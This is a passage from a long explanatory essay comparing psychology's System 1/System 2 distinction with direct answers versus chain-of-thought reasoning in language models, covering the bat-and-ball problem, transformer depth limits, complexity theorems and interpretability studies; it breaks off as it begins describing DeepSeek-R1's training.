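# System 1 and System 2 in machine learning: fast answers, slow reasoning and reliability

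## The two kinds of thinking in psychology, and three ways of applying them to machines

System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' names for two kinds of human thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, and people use it to recognise a friend's face or see that 2 plus 2 makes 4. System 2 is slow and deliberate. Multiplying 23 by 48 in one's head requires it, because one has to remember the intermediate results. Theories built on this contrast are called dual-process theories. They grew out of experiments on reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised them in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

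Researchers in artificial intelligence have borrowed the terms System 1 and System 2 but use them in at least three conflicting ways, so the same chatbot is System 1 under one usage and System 2 under another. The psychology helps in choosing between these usages because psychologists have argued for decades over which features distinguish the two kinds of thinking and which merely tend to occur together.

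### Where the distinction came from

Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans gave one of the first explicit dual-process accounts in 1975, to explain how people fail at a four-card puzzle. The cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is A and 7, because only a card that pairs an A with some other number can break the rule. Turning over the 3 doesn't help, since any letter on its back would be consistent with the rule. Around 10% of people choose correctly, according to Evans and Stanovich (2013) in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. Most people pick the A alone, or the A and the 3, the two cards mentioned in the rule.

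Wason and Evans proposed that a fast process picks out the cards that match the wording, and that a slower process attempts the logic but often fails to override that choice. They also noticed that people justified their choices with reasons that had not driven them (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*).

In 1996 Steven Sloman drew the line differently, between an associative system, which works by similarity and past association, and a rule-based system, which works on symbols much as logic does. His main evidence was that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs at once, knowing that logic gives one answer while still feeling that the other is right. Keith Stanovich coined the neutral labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 to avoid favouring any one theory, and a paper he wrote with Richard West in 2000 helped to make them standard. Stanovich and West were interested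 in why some people reason better than others. They attributed the difference mainly to how much capacity a person has for System 2 thinking and how inclined the person is to use it when System 1 has already supplied an answer.

### Working memory as the dividing line

By then the theories came with long lists of paired features. In these lists, System 1 was fast, unconscious, parallel, associative and prone to bias, while System 2 was slow, conscious, serial, rule-based and correct. Evans and Stanovich reduced the lists to a short definition and treated the remaining features as non-essential.

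They define a process of the first kind as autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears. It also makes minimal demands on working memory, the small mental store where a person holds and works on information for a few seconds. A process of the second kind requires working memory. Stanovich adds that it involves "cognitive decoupling", or keeping a supposition separate from one's actual beliefs. A person does this when asking, "suppose the ball did cost 10 cents, what would the bat cost?"

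The other features on the lists, including speed, effort, awareness and accuracy, are correlates. Using working memory usually makes thinking slow, because working memory holds little and handles things in sequence, but a slow process isn't necessarily deliberate. Evans and Stanovich also replaced "System" with the older terms Type 1 and Type 2, because "System 1" suggests a single mental system when the label covers many processes, including face recognition, emotional reactions and habits that practice has made automatic. Writers on AI have mostly kept the "System" labels.

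People mistake accuracy for part of the definition more often than any other correlate. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy that fast thinking is always wrong and slow thinking always right, and they say the accuracy of intuition depends on the environment. Intuition does well in what they call a benign environment, where a person has practised many times on the useful cues and nobody is trying to exploit the person's habits. A hostile environment lacks such cues, or contains someone who arranges them for gain, as a supermarket does when it lays out its floor to maximise sales. Psychologists make laboratory puzzles hostile on purpose by designing them so that the quick answer is wrong.

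### The bat-and-ball problem

The best-known puzzle of this kind comes from *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005). A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball.

Most people immediately think of "10 cents". *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, an online essay, quotes Kahneman and Frederick's explanation that $1.10 separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents seems about the right size. But if the ball costs 10 cents and the bat $1.00, the difference is only 90 cents. To solve the problem, let the ball cost *b*. The bat then costs *b* + 1.00, so together they cost 2*b* + 1.00 = 1.10, which gives *b* = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

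"10 cents" is an intuitive error, the specific wrong answer that a trick question is designed to elicit. Frederick had several reasons to think that people think of this answer first and have to reject it to get the problem right. It was by far the most common wrong answer. Some people had crossed out "10 cents" on paper and written "5 cents" next to it, and nobody had done the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of people would get it right, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%.

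People do much better on a problem that has the same form as the bat-and-ball problem but more awkward numbers. A banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. (The bagel costs 12 cents.) So the algebra cannot be the main obstacle in the bat-and-ball problem. People seem to get it wrong because an answer comes to mind before they have done any algebra.

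Frederick combined the problem with two others into the Cognitive Reflection Test and gave it to 3,428 people, mostly university students. Only 17% solved all three problems, and 33% solved none. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-scoring location, fewer than half solved all three. Researchers now give similar problems to language models.

### What the critics say

Some critics deny that there are two kinds of thinking. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, a 2009 review, Keren and Schul questioned the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. They argued mainly that the features assigned to each system don't always occur together, since a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer made a similar objection by counting the possible combinations of features. Six either-or features allow 2⁶ = 64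 combinations, and if the features came only in two fixed sets, 62 of those combinations should never occur.

Evans and Stanovich accept that the features don't always occur together, but deny that this undermines their position. They reply that no particular theorist ever claimed they always did. They argue that a distinction between two types needs only one property that every process of one type has and every process of the other lacks, and they propose the use of working memory as that property.

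Some of the best experiments on whether the property explains how people reason concern what psychologists call belief bias. In one, participants judged this argument: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, yet 71% of participants accepted the argument as valid. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form that ended "some millionaires are not rich people". Evans and Stanovich concede that these figures alone show only that belief and logic both influence the answer, which a single process could also produce. Their stronger evidence comes from experiments that strain working memory by rushing people or making them remember something else at the same time. Under strain, people reason less logically and rely more on belief, whereas if strain merely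 made the task harder, they should guess more and make random errors.

That is good evidence that working memory affects which answer a person gives, but weaker evidence for two distinct types of process, because a critic can still describe a single process that falls back on less demanding rules when it can't apply more demanding ones. Evans and Stanovich hold that Type 1 thinking supplies a default answer, which Type 2 thinking may replace, whereas Sloman has the two running side by side. *Only One?*, a commentary published alongside Evans and Stanovich's article, objected that this default-and-override model looks much like the single-process model Evans and Stanovich opposed. *The dual-process turn* (2016) argued that the retreat from "systems" to "types" also fails as a defence. A comparison with machines can proceed without settling this dispute, because it relies only on the more modest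 claim that some thinking passes through a limited workspace and some does not.

Another line of criticism accepts that there are two kinds of thinking but disputes that the fast kind is error-prone and the slow kind reliable. Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, argue that deliberation is often a poor way to correct bias. Telling people to stop and think improves their answers only slightly. Paying them to be right, even with very large sums, does not help much and on some problems makes their answers worse. In a large meta-analysis, Beucler, De Neys and their co-workers looked at people who had given a biased answer and then had time to reconsider. Longer thinking mostly helped those who were not very biased to begin with, and did little to raise the chance of a correction among the most biased.

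Deliberation can still help, but only if a person has something useful to do with the extra time. Someone who thinks of writing down the equation for the bat and ball will solve the problem, while someone who doesn't may spend the extra minutes confirming "10 cents". Evans and Stanovich describe a related obstacle: people who feel confident in their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

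Beucler and De Neys also defend intuition. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two" and overlook that the Ark was Noah's. Yet they are less confident in that answer than in their correct answers to ordinary questions, even under a strict deadline and a memory task that leave hardly any room for deliberation. So people seem to detect part of the problem intuitively, even when they answer wrongly. Beucler and De Neys acknowledge that none of this contradicts Evans and Stanovich. They are criticizing the popular version of the theory, in which System 1 makes the mistakes and System 2 corrects them. This version tends to be the one that appears in discussions of AI.

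### How a language model produces an answer

A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The input is encoded as a list of numbers and goes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the ones its developers want. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, or just a pass.

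Some networks produce their full output in one pass. A classifier, for example, takes in an email and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam".

A language model is a network trained to predict how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One pass yields a probability for every token that might come next. The software around the network picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Roitman gives the standard formula, in which *x* is the input and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer:

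p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and all the tokens before it. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 passes, one for each token. Writing things down matters for such a system because what it has already written becomes part of the input for the next pass.

If someone gives a language model the bat-and-ball problem and asks only for the price, the model gives a direct answer, without intermediate steps, and has to produce the number in one pass or very few. The model could instead first write that the ball costs *b*, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, and the two together cost 2*b* + 1.00. These written steps are its chain of thought. The equation is then already in its input when it produces the price, so only a small calculation remains.

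Ordinary language models can write a chain of thought when a user asks for one. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further to write a long chain of thought before answering, without being asked. They usually do this with reinforcement learning rather than by training the model to imitate existing text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, for example by checking the final number, and training makes the kind of writing that scored well more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early reasoning models.

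### Three mappings

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (training networks with many layers), called for "System 2 deep learning" in 2019, before chatbots were in common use. According to Roitman's summary, Bengio held that deep learning mainly did the work of System 1, and that System 2 abilities would require architectures designed for step-by-step reasoning that combines simple parts into complex ones. Researchers have since applied the comparison in several ways.

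One usage equates System 1 with neural networks and System 2 with symbolic programs, which follow explicit, human-written rules. A game-playing program can combine the two: a network suggests promising moves, and a search procedure applies the rules of the game to work out where each would lead. Roitman cites an argument by Grady Booch and colleagues that human-level AI needs both fast pattern matching and deliberate reasoning, and hybrid designs are a natural way to supply them. The mapping follows Sloman's contrast between association and rules, and it has the same weakness. Evans objected to calling System 2 "rule-based" because any automatic process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense. Another problem is that a language model working through a page of algebra would still count as System 1, because it is a neural network.

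The AI industry most often draws the line inside the language model, calling a direct answer System 1 and an answer after a chain of thought System 2. Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, took this view in July 2026 when he described the move from fast pattern recognition to System 2 reasoning as AI's next milestone, with large language models evolving into large reasoning models (Lee, 2026, *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches*). This is a company's account of its own direction, and it repeats the popular assumption that slower thinking is deeper.

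Roitman's guide for engineers draws the line differently. It counts classifiers and other models that return a decision in one or a few passes as System 1, and language models as "quintessential System 2 machines", whether or not they write out any reasoning. The motive is practical, since many software decisions are choices from a short list, and generating text one token at a time is a slow and expensive way to make them. Roitman calls the terminology a conceptual analogy, not a claim that networks work as human minds do.

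The table applies the three usages to the same four cases.

| Case | Direct answer = System 1, chain of thought = System 2 | Neural network = System 1, symbolic program = System 2 | Classifier = System 1, language model = System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier labels an email as spam | System 1 | System 1 | System 1 |
| A language model, asked whether the email is spam, answers "yes" at once | System 1 | System 1 | System 2 |
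| The same language model writes a page of steps and then answers a mathematics question | System 2 | System 1 | System 2 |
| A tax program applies the rules its programmers wrote | No place | System 2 | No place |

Roitman sorts systems by whether they need one pass or many, and by whether they return a fixed kind of decision or free text. The two tests give matching results for a spam classifier and for a reasoning model, but not for a language model that immediately answers "yes". That answer is free text, yet it takes hardly more computation than the classifier's label. Keren and Schul raised the same problem with two-system theories of human thinking.

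For that reason it is better to keep the names System 1 and System 2 for people and to describe machines by what they do. The comparison worth pursuing is between a direct answer and an answer after a chain of thought. It comes closest to the feature that Evans and Stanovich treat as defining, because a chain of thought holds intermediate results where later steps can use them, which is part of what working memory does for a person. It also allows clean experiments, because a researcher can test the same model, with the same weights, with and without written steps, whereas a neural network and a symbolic program differ in nearly every respect.

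The likeness is only partial. Even in a single pass, a network computes intermediate results of a kind and sends them from layer to layer, so a direct answer is not necessarily a reflex. A language model also uses the same layers and weights to produce the hasty "10 cents" and every line of the careful algebra, so it does not contain two systems.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, think the same may be true of people. They model human beings as language models whose behaviour all comes from one operation, pattern completion. In their account, a rule that someone can state guides behaviour by being present in the current context, much like text in a model's input, while an unspoken habit is stored in long-term memory. They offer this as an alternative explanation of the findings that dual-process theorists rely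 on. If they are right, the critics who saw only one kind of process in human thinking were at least partly right, and fast and slow thought differ in the source of the information they use.

Human working memory, though, is small and private, while a chain of thought can run to many thousands of tokens and other people can read it.

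## What a network can compute in one pass, and what written steps add

Writing intermediate steps helps a language model because its network can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps in one pass, although it can do an enormous amount of work in parallel. People who dismiss direct answers as mere pattern recognition are in effect claiming that this limit is very tight, and whether they are right depends on how much the network can compute in a single pass.

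### One token's path through a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out its mathematics. Suppose the input is the bat-and-ball problem followed by "The ball costs $", and the model has to produce the next token.

The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token itself to a vector for its position in the text. Each layer then updates the vector at every position.

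A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at position *i* with the key at position *j* to get a score, *s*ᵢⱼ, for how relevant *j* is to *i*. Then it turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

The result at position *i* is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For example, if the last position gives a high weight to "1.10", information about the total price moves to that position. In language models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

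The second part of the layer, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second table. The layer adds each part's output to its input vector, which can preserve information from earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

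All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a longer input means more work per layer but no more layers. The layers run in order because each needs the output of the one below. During a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If a high layer computes that 2*b* = 0.10, no lower layer can use that result in the same pass. But if the model writes "2*b* = 0.10" as text, that text becomes input to the next pass, where all the layers are available for the next step.

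### Circuit depth and opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a crude measure of how many steps a pass contains. An attention layer does more in sequence than a simple multiplication, and engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses a measure from complexity theory. It treats the network as a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate may combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

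Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a circuit can do them with a depth of only 3. It adds four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding *n* numbers this way takes a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up.

The depth of a network is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. A circuit is reasonably sized if its number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights. Without this limit, a lookup table with an entry for every possible input could count as a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable for a large network, but the depth of any such circuit that computes the function is an upper bound.

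Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such path that does not pass through anything a person can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each token an ordinary language model writes as readable, so the count restarts with every token. The opaque serial depth of a long answer is therefore the depth of one pass, measured at the longest input.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

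- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and sets a negative result to zero (depth 1). That makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the four products in two rounds (2) and sets a negative result to zero (1). That makes 4.
- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2). That makes 3.

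The network performs 47 operations, but no chain in which each operation depends on the one before it is longer than 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose weights are public. The smallest version, with about 1 billion weights, has a depth of at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the input. At its maximum input length, that comes to 4,490. The bound for the largest version, with 27 billion weights, is 11,662. The largest version has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high, and doubling the length of its input raises that bound by 20 steps.

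Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives a rule of thumb for standard transformers, using slightly different gates:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17)

Here *D* is the length of the vectors, and both logarithms round up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the vector length adds 400 to the depth and doubling the input adds 100, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Among open-source models that write out a chain of thought, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found none with a depth above 17,000. It also found that depth has grown little in recent years. Developers have mostly added serial computation by having models write more.

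Other designs could change this. The table compares how depth grows in several architectures. O(…) means "grows no faster than this, apart from a constant factor", and *L* is the number of layers. The last column uses *L* = 50, *D* = 4,096 and *T* = 131,072 and leaves out constant factors, so its figures are useful only for comparison.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Illustration |
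|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)) | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | O((*L* + *T*) log *D*) | about 1.6 million |
| Continuous latent reasoning, with 1,000 unwritten steps | O(*L* × steps × (log *T* + log *D*)) | about 1.5 million |

In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. The depth figure for this method assumes that nobody can read those vectors. The figure for recurrent architectures can also be far too high for a particular design. Redwood Research points out that one can rearrange the calculations of Mamba, a well-known recurrent architecture, to run largely in parallel, so its true depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's. Running the same layers several times per token, known as recurrent depth, multiplies the depth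 by the number of repetitions.

The largest Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 11,662 serial steps, so it can't carry out a longer serial calculation in one pass. This limit doesn't show that the model has learned to use more than a few of those steps for any particular problem.

### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists were already studying the same limit in circuits made of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. AND, OR and majority gates can take any number of inputs, so these circuits can add up a list of *n* numbers in a fixed number of steps, while circuits of two-input gates would need log₂ *n* steps.

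TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth does not depend on the input length and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. AC⁰ is a smaller class, without majority gates. Several papers have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering directly, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the proof builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joins these circuits together. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit. The result assumes that the numbers inside the network have a precision of about log *n* bits for an input of length *n*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the precision is constant, the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰.

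One problem thought to lie beyond TC⁰ is finding the final order of five cups in a row, given a list of instructions for repeatedly rearranging them. Someone who writes down the order after each instruction needs only the latest order and the next instruction to continue. A transformer that answers directly has to combine the whole list within its fixed number of layers.

How much written steps help depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a number of steps proportional to log *n* adds little, and they could not find a concrete reasoning problem for which it helps. With a number proportional to *n*, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which includes tracking the cups. If the number may grow as any fixed power of *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class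 that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power of *n*. Their general result, leaving out logarithmic factors, is:

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²)

TIME(*t*) contains the problems that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can solve in *t* steps. CoT(*t*) contains the problems that a transformer can solve after writing *t* tokens. To prove that CoT(*t*) includes everything in TIME(*t*), Merrill and Sabharwal have the transformer write one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it uses attention to work out which symbol the machine would read next. It adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that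 step.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits. With *T* written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can, intuitively because each token can hold the output of one gate. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Adding numbers and keeping the remainder, which is in TC⁰, needed very few layers, and one layer was enough to tell odd from even. On the other three tasks, which included a version of the cup problem, models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote intermediate steps succeeded with only a few layers.

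### What the theorems leave open

The limit on direct answers holds for every possible setting of the weights, so training cannot remove it. But the claim that the cup problem lies beyond this limit relies on a conjecture. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC⁰ is smaller than P as an open question.

The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its vectors. The idealised attention may not matter much, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual kind of attention can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write.

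The larger problem is that all these theorems describe what happens as inputs grow indefinitely, while real questions are short. A calculation that looks serial can also sometimes be done in few sequential steps. With the cups, one can combine the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. A list of 1,024 instructions takes only ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), proved that a transformer can do this kind of tracking if its depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length. A model with dozens of layers could therefore, in principle, handle quite long lists in one pass.

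Chen, Peng and Wu proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that multi-layer transformers must fail at certain serial tasks once the input is long enough. For a language model with 7 billion weights, that length is about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens, according to Kurtulush (2026) in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, so the theorem does not apply to any prompt a person could type.

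Experiments can locate the limit at realistic lengths. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible orders, supplying the correct running result at every position during training. In one pass, models with two layers could follow about 8 instructions, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. In these models, the number of instructions grew faster than the number of layers.

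Similar models that wrote a chain of thought were right every time on lists of up to 128 instructions. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about chance for 60 possible orders, so the models had been using what they wrote. Accuracy was also at chance when the models wrote only every second or every fourth order. A four-layer model should easily be able to combine a few instructions in one pass, so the models seem not to have learned a solution that their architecture allows.

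Large general-purpose models also fall short of what their architecture permits. He and colleagues described the 60 positions in ordinary language, as rotations of an object, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Without a chain of thought, none scored above 3%, even with four rotations. A specially trained two-layer network can follow twice as many, so the theorem cannot explain why much deeper models fail at four. The Qwen3 models did have a harder task, because they had to look up each rotation's effect in the prompt. With a full chain of thought, the 32-billion-weight model reached 62% at four rotations and 29% at eight, but beyond eight no model exceeded 7.5%. A long enough chain makes the problem solvable in theory, but a model can still make mistakes while writing it.

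### How much mathematics fits into a direct answer

The best evidence that a single pass can do substantial work comes from larger models. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave language models fairly easy mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. He estimated each model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. The time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The figure had been doubling roughly every nine months across successive models.

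The human times are the weak point because they were estimated rather than measured. Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long the median participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, would take. The estimates looked reasonable to Greenblatt, but a systematic error in them would shift the result. Human time also doesn't directly measure serial reasoning. A person might spend two minutes on several multiplications that a network can do in parallel, so a problem that takes a person 3.5 minutes may not require 3.5 minutes of serial reasoning.

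Memorisation could also inflate such scores. On well-known competition problems, Opus 4.5 immediately gave the right answer 80 to 90% of the time, regardless of difficulty, which strongly suggests it had seen the answers in training. The measurements therefore used problems from more obscure sources, where accuracy fell as difficulty rose.

On those problems, Opus 4.5 answered 45% correctly. It answered 51% correctly when the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem as filler tokens. The numbers contain no information about the solution, and the model did not write them itself. Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem several times raises scores substantially.

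Filler can help because each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute. All those positions go through the layers at the same time, and the final position can gather their results. As He and colleagues put it, filler adds width and not depth. The network can do more work in parallel, such as several parts of an arithmetic problem, but the longest chain of dependent steps stays almost the same. A chain of thought differs because each new token can depend on the result of an earlier pass.

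Language models released before 2024 could not use filler in this way without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which replacing a commercial model's chain of thought with dots brought no gain over a direct answer. In its tests on newer models, various types of filler improved accuracy across different tasks. The gains levelled off as the filler got longer, and very long filler made answers worse.

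A six-point gain is small compared with the effect of a real chain of thought. He et al. let four open reasoning models finish their chains of thought on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, then replaced the chains with filler and made the models answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. The models still solved 13 to 33% of the MATH-500 problems, with the largest model solving the most, though they may have remembered some of the answers.

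He and colleagues also cut reasoning chains short. When they kept the first half of Qwen3-32B's chain, the model scored 33% on the 2024 AIME, and the retained text already contained the correct answer for 38% of the problems. When they kept three quarters, it scored 60%, and the text contained the answer for 68%. The model rarely made up for the missing reasoning in the pass that produced the answer.

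### Which tasks benefit from written steps

Kurtulush compared direct answers with chains of thought on five common benchmarks. The three models were Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion weights, Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. None of them was trained as a reasoning model.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Change with a chain of thought, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems that take 2 to 8 steps | +54 to +68 |
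| MATH | Competition mathematics | +55 to +68 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | −29 (Qwen 7B), +9 (Llama 8B), +23 (Qwen 32B) |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice science questions | 0 to +3 |

The mathematics results are more informative when broken down by problem complexity than when averaged. Kurtulush sorted the MATH problems by number of equations, a rough guide to how many steps depend on one another. Answering directly, the larger Qwen model solved 45% of problems with one equation but only 15% of those with seven or more. With a chain of thought, its accuracy barely changed, from 88% to 83%. On GSM8K, direct accuracy fell from 54% to 7% as the number of steps rose, though the longest group had only 14 problems.

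Two results went against Kurtulush's predictions. One prediction was that needless written steps would harm performance on MMLU and ARC, where most questions depend on recalling a fact, but they did no significant harm on either. Direct answers were already right on 69 to 95% of those questions, which left little room for improvement, and some of the questions may have been in the models' training data.

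The other surprise was on HumanEval, where the smaller Qwen model fell from 74% to 46% when it had to explain before writing code. This is the only significant harm in the study, but we can learn little from it about single passes. A "direct" answer could run to 256 tokens, enough to write a whole function, so the test compared coding straight away with explaining first. Kurtulush doesn't explain the drop, but something besides programming ability was probably affecting the scores, because the larger Qwen model scored only 62% when it wrote code directly, twelve points below the smaller one.

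The study also applies the theory somewhat loosely. Kurtulush assigns the mathematics benchmarks to the hardest problems in P and the multiple-choice benchmarks to TC⁰. Those classes describe how difficulty grows with input length, and a fixed collection of short questions has no such growth. When another language model labelled individual questions by type of computation, its labels agreed poorly with Kurtulush's. A chain of thought gives a model more total computation as well as more serial steps, and the study's design can't separate their effects. The decline in the accuracy of direct answers as steps accumulate is still solid evidence, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

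Depth alone cannot explain that decline. The larger Qwen model has 64 layers and struggled with seven arithmetic steps, while He and colleagues' eight-layer networks could follow about 110 rearrangements. The small networks' task was easier in one respect, because the instructions arrived in order and always called for the same operation. In a word problem, the model must also work out which operation comes next and which numbers it applies to. A general-purpose model would have to have learned to do all of that in sequence within its layers, and its training may never have required it.

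### Does one pass amount to pattern recognition?

Test scores can't show how a network reaches a direct answer, because very different methods can produce the same score. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the network's internal activity and changing it to see how the answer is affected.

Some of what researchers have found inside language models does look like pattern recognition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied the parts of several models that do arithmetic. They found many individual units that each responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range or the result leaving a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each unit slightly raised the probability of the answers that fitted its pattern, and the right answer usually ended up the most probable. They called this a "bag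 of heuristics", and found no general procedure of the kind children learn at school.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. But the study also found intermediate steps within a single pass. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas and then used that representation to arrive at Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

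The model could also plan. Before it began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had activated possible rhymes for the end of the line, and it then wrote towards one of them. When the researchers suppressed the chosen word, the model wrote a line that ended in a different rhyme. The findings show that a pass can hold a goal and that the goal affects what the model writes, but not how often this happens, because the researchers studied one fairly small model on selected examples.

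In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors to infer what a model would write later from its internal vectors while it was writing a chain of thought. On tasks that combine several steps, the predictors could recover the final answer only near the end, once the model had completed the relevant calculation. If the model had worked out its route at the start, they should have recovered the answer early. The predictors also did much worse on words further ahead.

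Early in the chain, the vectors often contained a faint signal of the answer, which Xu and colleagues call a "pattern-matching gist". This signal was less accurate than the answers the same models gave when they had to respond directly, possibly because a model computes less in its first pass when it will write out the steps anyway. If so, these early vectors understate what a single pass can do.

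A model can therefore do more than recognize patterns in one pass. For example, it can derive Texas on the way to Austin, or choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Arithmetic is closer to pattern recognition, since the model's internal method can be a collection of narrow rules even when the answer is correct. The same network does both kinds of processing, so we can't tell which kind produced an answer just from knowing it took one pass. The number of dependent steps in the problem is a better guide, because direct answers become unreliable as those steps accumulate. In today's general-purpose models, this happens long before the problem reaches any proven limit of the architecture.

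## How training builds slow reasoning and turns it into fast answers

A language model can learn to reason in writing by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. Training can also teach a model to give immediately an answer that it first needed many steps to reach. A quick answer from a trained system may therefore depend on a lot of earlier slow reasoning.

### Practising on problems with checkable answers

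The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a base model, one that had only learned to predict text, and trained it into a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each practice question, the training went like this:

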